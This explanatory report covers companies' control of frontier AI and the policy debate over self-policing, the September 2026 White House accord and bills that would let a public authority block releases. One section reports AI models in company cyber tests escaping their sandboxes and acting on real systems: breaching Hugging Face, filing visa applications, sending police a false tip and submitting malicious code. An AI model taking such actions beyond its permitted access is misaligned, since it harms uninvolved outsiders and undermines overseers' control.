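# Private Development of Frontier AI and Public Attempts to Restrain It

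## How a few companies came to build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer research questions and carry out long computer tasks with little help. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build them and decide when and to whom to release them. Universities and government laboratories, which did much of the earlier work on AI, now play a supporting role. Public institutions have begun to challenge the companies' control over release. In June 2026, for example, a US government order took two models made by the company Anthropic offline worldwide for 18 days.

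### What a frontier model is, and what it takes to control one

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, usually in two stages. In pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next piece of each passage in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into a usable product by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that score well on chosen tasks. Many of a model's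 safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests, are added at this stage. Others, such as filters and monitoring, operate around the finished model. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these safeguards.

Companies usually deploy a model, or make it available to users, by running it on computers they own or rent. Users send requests over the internet and receive only the answers, so the weights never leave those computers. The company can monitor the model's use, turn customers away, and alter the model or quickly withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines, and nobody can recall those copies.

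Control of a model therefore depends on the weights, which are the file needed to run it, and on computing power, or compute. A developer needs compute once to produce the weights and then continuously to run them, and serving millions of people takes whole data centres. A public authority can issue orders to the company that holds the weights or to the owner of the machines. Once thousands of strangers hold copies of the weights, the authority no longer has a particular person or company to give orders to.

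### Privatisation and public control

AI was not privatised in the usual sense of a government selling a public asset, as Britain did when it sold shares in British Telecom in 1984. No state owned OpenAI or Google DeepMind and then sold it.

"Privatisation" fits better as a description of where research capacity has gone. The people, the machines and the ability to train a leading model used to be largely in universities and public laboratories, and are now largely in companies. The word can also describe private decisions on matters of public consequence, such as whether a model with dangerous skills is safe to release, who gets access first and what the model will refuse to do. That use needs a qualification, because public bodies had mostly never made these decisions and so did not hand them over. Companies make them because they had the models first.

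Public control here means the ability of institutions answerable to the public to decide, by known and reviewable rules, whether and how a technology is used. It does not require public ownership. For example, aviation authorities can ground privately built and operated aircraft. Government intervention also doesn't always amount to public control. An official who can halt a model by private order is exercising state power without public control if there is no published standard for the decision and no court or legislature can review it.

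### How much the companies hold

The AI Index gives the broadest count of who builds AI models, using a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, or 91.6%. Companies and universities together produced five, other organizations two, and a university working alone one. OpenAI led with 19 models, ahead of Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

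"Notable" is a wider category than "frontier". A model can enter the list by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited. The list is also incomplete. These limitations probably do not inflate the companies' share, since a citation test should favour universities if it favours anyone.

Stanford has published two sets of national totals for notable models in 2025. The full report lists 50 for the United States and 30 for China, while the web summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 and 35. The summary does not explain the difference, but its totals may be higher because they were counted later. According to a note in the full report, Epoch keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, and the report used the database as it stood on 12 February 2026. The figure of 50 is the better one to use because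 its date and method are on record.

The shift to private companies is clearer in supercomputers than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, press reports and existing lists to identify systems able to train large AI models, and included those with at least 1% of the performance of the strongest system at the time. It classified systems owned by companies as private and those owned by governments or universities as public. A mixed category covered systems with both kinds of owner and private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of computing performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

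The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and a single large machine can change the totals noticeably. But governments publicise their supercomputers and companies often do not, so the dataset probably misses a larger share of private machines than of public ones, and the actual shift toward private ownership may be larger. The performance of the leading company machines also grew faster, at 2.7-fold a year compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference increases the performance of company machines relative to public ones about eightfold.

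Newer figures from Epoch AI are based on chip sales instead of known machines. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, so ownership has also been concentrating within the private sector. The 71% is not comparable to the 80% above because it counts only these five companies, and some of the remaining 29% is also privately owned.

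The companies that own compute are not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading American developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Source of the machines |
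|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

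The medians add up to about 6.1 million, against a world total of 17.1 million in the AI Index. So the five developers used a little over a third of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest did other work, such as ranking advertisements or serving cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on computing power rented from other companies, and Anthropic rents some of its share from Google, a direct competitor. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world total, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

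In China the main developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance and Baidu. They are also companies, but they have closer ties to the state.

### Why the companies pulled ahead

Only a few companies build frontier AI partly because it is so expensive. Developers found that models trained with more compute were more capable, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chips improved much too slowly to offset that growth, so costs rose. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer, Summit at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. According to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single training run now costs roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 did in 2023.

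The cost of the final training run understates the cost of entry, because that run follows a long series of experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of released models. Based on stock-market filings from two much smaller Chinese companies, they found that final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error and cover only three companies. Still, a newcomer that budgets for one training run has covered a small part of what the leaders spend. It may be able to spend less on experiments if it can copy what the leaders learned. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's and does not.

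Money alone does not explain the timing, however. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the world's most powerful AI supercomputer in June 2023 was still Oak Ridge's Frontier, a public machine. GPT-4 had been out for three months by then. Some company may have had a bigger machine that it did not publicise, but the US government clearly owned hardware of roughly the scale needed to train such a model. Oak Ridge's machines served many sciences, while companies used theirs to train models they could sell. Until about 2023, then, the public sector fell behind at least partly because it had different goals.

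After that, the sums grew beyond ordinary public budgets, and access to capital began to matter more. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that corporate investment in AI worldwide reached $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Private investment made up $344.7 billion of this, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A company can also borrow against future sales. In November 2025 Anthropic, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the build-out, much of which lenders committed before the company's revenue rose sharply. A university cannot raise money that way, and a public laboratory has to wait for its legislature to approve funding.

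Revenue then began to pay for more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year before. For 2025, Anthropic expected about $9.7 billion of expenses on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, so investors were covering more than half the cost. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports that the company took in more in three months of 2026 than it had expected to spend in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the following quarter. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle in which investment buys better machines, the machines yield better models, and the models attract users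 and further investment. Public research has no equivalent cycle, because a good result at a national laboratory may help the next grant application but does not bring in revenue on this scale.

Research staff were the other large expense. In an earlier study of training costs, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing a model to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and only 2–6% to energy. Companies drew many of these researchers from universities. In a 2021 paper, Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues used publication records to trace researchers' careers and found a growing net flow from academia into industry, above all from elite universities into companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Highly cited researchers and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's models, were more likely to move. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in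 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. This hiring was partly an effect of the other causes, since researchers were drawn by the companies' computers and salaries. It also made the shift harder to reverse, because a government can buy chips in a year or two but would have to recruit the people who know how to use a hundred thousand of them at once from their current employers.

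### One data centre against a research budget

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing hardware would cost about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists one data centre of roughly that size, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026.

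The enacted US federal budget for AI research outside defence was $2,977.5 million in fiscal year 2024, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The up-front cost of the data centre equals nearly 13 years of funding at that level.

That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a one-time purchase against a yearly budget. Epoch AI spreads the purchase over the working life of the buildings and servers and estimates a cost of about $8.5 million per megawatt per year, or $8.5 billion per year for the whole site. This is 2.9 times the federal AI research budget. If the servers last only three years, the ratio rises to about 4.4, and if they last seven, it falls to about 2.4. The site's annual cost is also nearly as much as the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across the sciences. Congress gave the foundation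 $8.75 billion for 2026, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

The final training runs of OpenAI's released models in 2024 cost about $500 million together, a sixth of the federal AI research budget. A determined government could pay for that. But OpenAI's research compute that year, which included those runs, cost $5 billion, more than the entire federal AI research budget.

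The federal figure excludes military research and includes work on robots and data systems that has little to do with frontier models. A commercial data centre serves customers as well as researchers. More importantly, the comparison measures how much money public AI research receives, which is a political choice, rather than how much a rich state could afford to spend. Several governments, including those of France, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, have begun to fund their own computing projects, though most are small compared with the leading American sites.

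### The state as funder and customer

These companies have depended on government support. The US government paid for the machines that led the field in 2019, and it still funds a good deal of basic research. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment, the largest cost, from sales tax. The federal government is also a customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are modest for companies with revenue in the tens of billions, so the government's influence as a buyer probably comes more from the access and standing it can offer than from the money.

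Public and private money are harder to separate in China. Government guidance funds, which seek financial returns while serving the state's strategic aims, invested an estimated $912 billion across many industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Lynch notes that comparing only private investment therefore probably understates China's spending. Sales of services to businesses and government are one of the main sources of income for the six leading Chinese developers. Together, these developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on performance rankings in March 2026.

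### What the companies no longer disclose

As development moved into companies, outsiders came to know less about it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without the code used to train them, and only four had training code under an open-source licence. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates major developers on how much they reveal about data, compute, risks and usage policies, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. Developers often disclosed the least about the most capable models.

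Counting releases of training code overstates the secrecy in one respect, because a developer can withhold the code but still publish a model's weights, which lets anyone test the model. But outside researchers get neither the code nor the weights of a frontier model that runs only on the company's own computers, so they cannot reproduce the results or independently check the company's safety claims. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments, too, may struggle to follow gains in capability, and that they increasingly lack data even on the computing infrastructure inside their own borders.

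Outsiders can work out some of this. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, building permits and visible cooling equipment, and believes about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders can't learn the contents of the training data this way, or the results of the tests a company ran before release. A public authority can get that information only if the company cooperates or the law lets the authority demand it.

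## The view that companies should lead and police themselves

One view is that companies should control frontier models themselves, since outsiders rely on them for most of what they know about the models. The companies would decide when a model is ready, check their own work and hire others to check it too. The government would write few new rules and use existing law against those who cause harm. President Donald Trump's administration took roughly this position in the autumn of 2026. The companies are divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

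### The case for self-policing

Supporters argue first that a developer's own engineers are likely to notice a new danger before anyone else, because only the developer has the training data, the records of failed experiments and the logs of how customers use a model.

That knowledge helps only if the company wants to act on it. Supporters expect it to, because unsafe products are bad for business. A bank won't connect an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to its accounts if it expects the agent to misbehave. Victims can sue, and a company that breaks a public safety promise may face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

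On this view, legislation is too slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months, and it may favor large companies over start-ups. Google can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that strict rules require, but a start-up may not be able to. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made that charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan for mandatory testing and government power to block risky training, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

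Supporters also argue that delay would do harm. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that spending on data centres has lifted the American economy and stock market, and that Trump expects "unbelievable growth" from the technology. He also sees a race with China that only one country can win. Delay can also weaken domestic security if it keeps useful tools from the people who defend computer networks.

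Trump's tone has varied more than his policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September). Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). These statements suggest that he accepts safeguards the companies choose and opposes most binding ones.

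The argument is weakest on incentives. Aircraft makers also know their products better than any regulator and lose customers after a crash. The US aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's engineers knew more about the faulty flight-control software than the authority did, and the prospect of lawsuits and lost orders did not make the company fix it in time. The authority certified many safe aircraft under the same system, so one failure doesn't discredit it. But in this case expertise and commercial self-interest did not prevent the crashes, even with a regulator involved.

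### The White House accord

The administration put the view into practice through a one-page agreement that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Its full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Some reports use only the first or second half of the title, though both refer to the same agreement. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

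The signatories were Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each signatory promised four layers of checks, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full. The first is the company's own controls. If a model in training becomes good at breaking into computer networks, these controls should detect the skill and keep the model out of systems it has no permission to enter. They must also cover biological and chemical threats. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, for instance whether the monitoring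 raised an alarm, and has any faults fixed. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses the same controls. The fourth is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single test method, as Business Standard notes. They also set no penalties and did not decide who picks the auditors. The four commitments do not require a company to publish an audit or to hold back a model that fails one.

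The text does not define "independent." Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that a company could therefore keep its promise even if its auditor had helped design the controls being audited, or had accepted a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs an audit business that would gain from stricter requirements, but American accounting had the same problem when auditors sold consulting services to the companies they audited. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress restricted the practice in 2002 and created a board to oversee auditors. The directors' committee at Meta has a similar problem with independence, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

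The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

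Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Zuckerberg described it as a significant positive step. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

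They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Such coordination between competitors may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The arrangement also weakens the argument about regulatory capture, since six of the industry's most powerful companies would write standards that smaller ones may later have to meet. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers were already unhappy in August, when the White House met the largest companies about frontier models and kept the resulting rulebook private.

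There is a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that President Joe Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against those promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI earned 83% of the available points, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies earned nothing for protecting their model weights. A company may do more than it discloses, so the scores probably understate compliance, but two years later outsiders could confirm only slightly more than half of what the companies had promised.

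### Restraint without an order

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a valuable new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although no law required it to. The company had found that the model was much better at hacking than its earlier models. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

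A company can gain publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, so the size of the advance matters. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This evidence makes the decision look like more than marketing. The restriction gave defenders about two months to prepare before Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

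Other companies have held back too. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and withheld their methods.

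All this supports the claim that developers can spot a danger early and will sometimes make sacrifices to contain it. But Anthropic alone chose which organisations got Mythos Preview, and those left out had no one to appeal to. It could also have reversed its decision at any time. One company's caution protects the public only until a less careful competitor builds something similar.

### The tests that reached real systems

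Between July and October 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. In the July case that drew the most attention, many of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environments and reached the internet.

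Anthropic then reported four cases of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It also faulted the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed cases, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

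In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that one test model had submitted visa applications. Another had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

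These cases weaken the argument from knowledge, because the failures occurred during the testing that self-policing depends on, and at least one went unnoticed for weeks. A company may also fail to act on what its employees know. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When the head of OpenAI's safety reports resigned that autumn and called its culture "broken", the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

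The argument from incentives is weakened more, because Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police bore the consequences of tests they had not agreed to, and customers have little reason to leave a developer over harm to somebody else. Lawsuits could in principle provide the missing incentive. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers.

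In the companies' favour, much of this is public because they disclosed it, and they changed their practices afterwards. Handing the tests to a government would not have guaranteed a better result. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in July with internet access on and some safeguards off, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

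### Who shapes the rules

Companies that police themselves can also influence whether anyone else regulates them. According to the AI Index, industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025. Some of that rise is because Congress can hardly learn about frontier models without asking the people who build them, but legislators still hear more of their evidence from people with a stake in the outcome.

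Campaign money has been less effective. Leading the Future, a group opposed to strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, so industry money was going to both sides. In the November midterms the industry groups opposed to strict regulation did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026).

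How much AI mattered to those results is uncertain. Transformer judged that it did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Both findings may be right, since voters can care about an issue without switching parties over it. Either way, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and several lawmakers already want to replace voluntary promises with law.

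### What would show that self-policing works

The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a release because an auditor working under the accord had found a serious fault, even though a competitor's model was already on sale. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview comes close, but the company made it on its own, five months before the accord existed.

Each company would also have to open its audit to inspection by naming the auditor, disclosing any other business between them and publishing what the audit covered and left out. If all six auditors reported no significant problems within months of the Hugging Face breach, that would be a reason to doubt the audits.

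Incident records could also help test whether companies police themselves well. A fall in reported incidents would be ambiguous, since a company can lower the number by looking less carefully. The records would be stronger evidence if they showed that companies found their own failures before the victims did, reported them within days, and had few failures per test even as testing grew. An outsider would have to check them. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel documents and executive testimony. The investigation may show whether the companies' voluntary disclosures were complete, but that check would come from a public authority with legal powers.

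## The view that a public authority should be able to block a release by law

Others want a statute that would let a public authority act before a model does harm, not only investigate afterwards. The authority could stop a company from releasing a dangerous frontier model or make it withdraw one already in use. Members of both parties in Congress have written bills of this kind, as has Anthropic, which would itself be subject to such a law.

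### Why not leave it to the company

The argument starts with harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the patients of a hospital that a criminal hacks with a new model's help. Economists call this an externality, and they expect a company to take too much risk when others would suffer the harm.

The developer is also badly placed to judge the risk, because it earns money only if it decides that the model is safe enough to sell. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that waits three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and each may therefore release sooner than all of them would like. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, pointed to both problems in October, when he blamed "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A law that binds every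 developer equally would make a company less likely to lose customers by waiting. An executive can therefore sell frontier models and ask for limits on them without contradiction.

Supporters conclude that a public body should decide whether a release can go ahead. They also want the statute to limit that body's power through published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal, so that officials cannot punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour.

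Lawsuits are the obvious alternative. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay or when victims may never identify who caused it. Frontier AI developers do know more than regulators, but a pandemic started with a model's help could cost more than any company owns, and investigators might never trace it to the model. That is a reason to have both liability and regulation. Amodei wants both, and wrote in November that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued.

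### Licensing or a power to block

Under licensing, a company may not release a model until the authority approves it, so delays keep safe models off the market along with dangerous ones. If the authority has only a power to block, the company may release the model unless the authority intervenes, and dangerous models get through when it acts too slowly. Licensing makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, as with a new medicine or an open-weight release. The case for it is weaker when the company runs the model itself and can withdraw it, though some harm may occur before it does.

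A few American proposals would require developers to get permission before releasing some AI systems. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has gone further, proposing a framework modelled on the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and its high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

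Most of the other proposals favor a power to block releases. In June 2026 Amodei compared it to the government's power to ground unsafe airplanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (2026). The comparison is only partly right. Aviation authorities also certify each design before it flies, and they can rely on decades of crash records and agreed engineering tests, which have no equivalent for frontier models.

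Either form depends on an authority with enough staff and tools to keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one framework that requires testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so the requirement would have little effect if CAISI lacked staff and tools. One House draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, which is 2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

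### Amodei's November plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the five elements of the law he wants:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
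- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- A company would have to meet set safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

The first two elements would let the government intervene before or during training as well as at release. That matters because a company can use a model in its own research for months without selling it to anyone.

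The wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a model could produce its successor in 30 days, a company could go through about 12 generations in a year without a wait, four with a 60-day wait, and three with a 90-day wait. However fast the models became, people would have at least two months to study each one before it helped build another. Under the plan, a qualified agency could extend the wait.

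Anthropic already makes its researchers wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as the company's own, which helps explain why Amodei wants it to apply to his competitors too. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Some members of Congress consider the plan too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI.

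The blogger thezvi makes a more practical criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports independent audits but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. As evidence, he cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy of its own. Evaluators inside a company would make it harder for the company to mislead. But according to thezvi, the companies that have promised such access have not fully provided it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

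### Five proposals compared

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the draft's main duties, and Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) gives its penalties.

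Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. They had published no text, so the reported terms come from Reuters interviews with people close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) relay those accounts. Anthropic's bill is a private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises it.

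| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Great American AI Act draft | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Commercial operators of a system that took over $100m of compute and earned at least $500m the year before | Any developer of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Frontier developers with revenue over $500m | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of very large models with over $500m of AI revenue or $1bn of AI research spending |
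| Trigger for a block | An incident outside testing: at least 10 deaths, $100m of damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment or loss of control | Imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1bn of property damage | No power to block | A government finding that the model is unsafe, on terms still under debate | Near-term risk on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
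| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | CAISI receives reports and writes voluntary standards | Federal government; Commerce could demand proof of safety and send auditors | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Role of a court | Federal appeals court reviews the order afterwards | Federal district court reviews final orders only | No blocking order to review | Company can challenge a block | Court must agree before a block |
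| Penalties | Up to $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an order | Up to $1m a day for reporting failures, $10m a day for defying an order; up to 10 years in prison | Up to $1m per violation per day | Unknown | Unknown |
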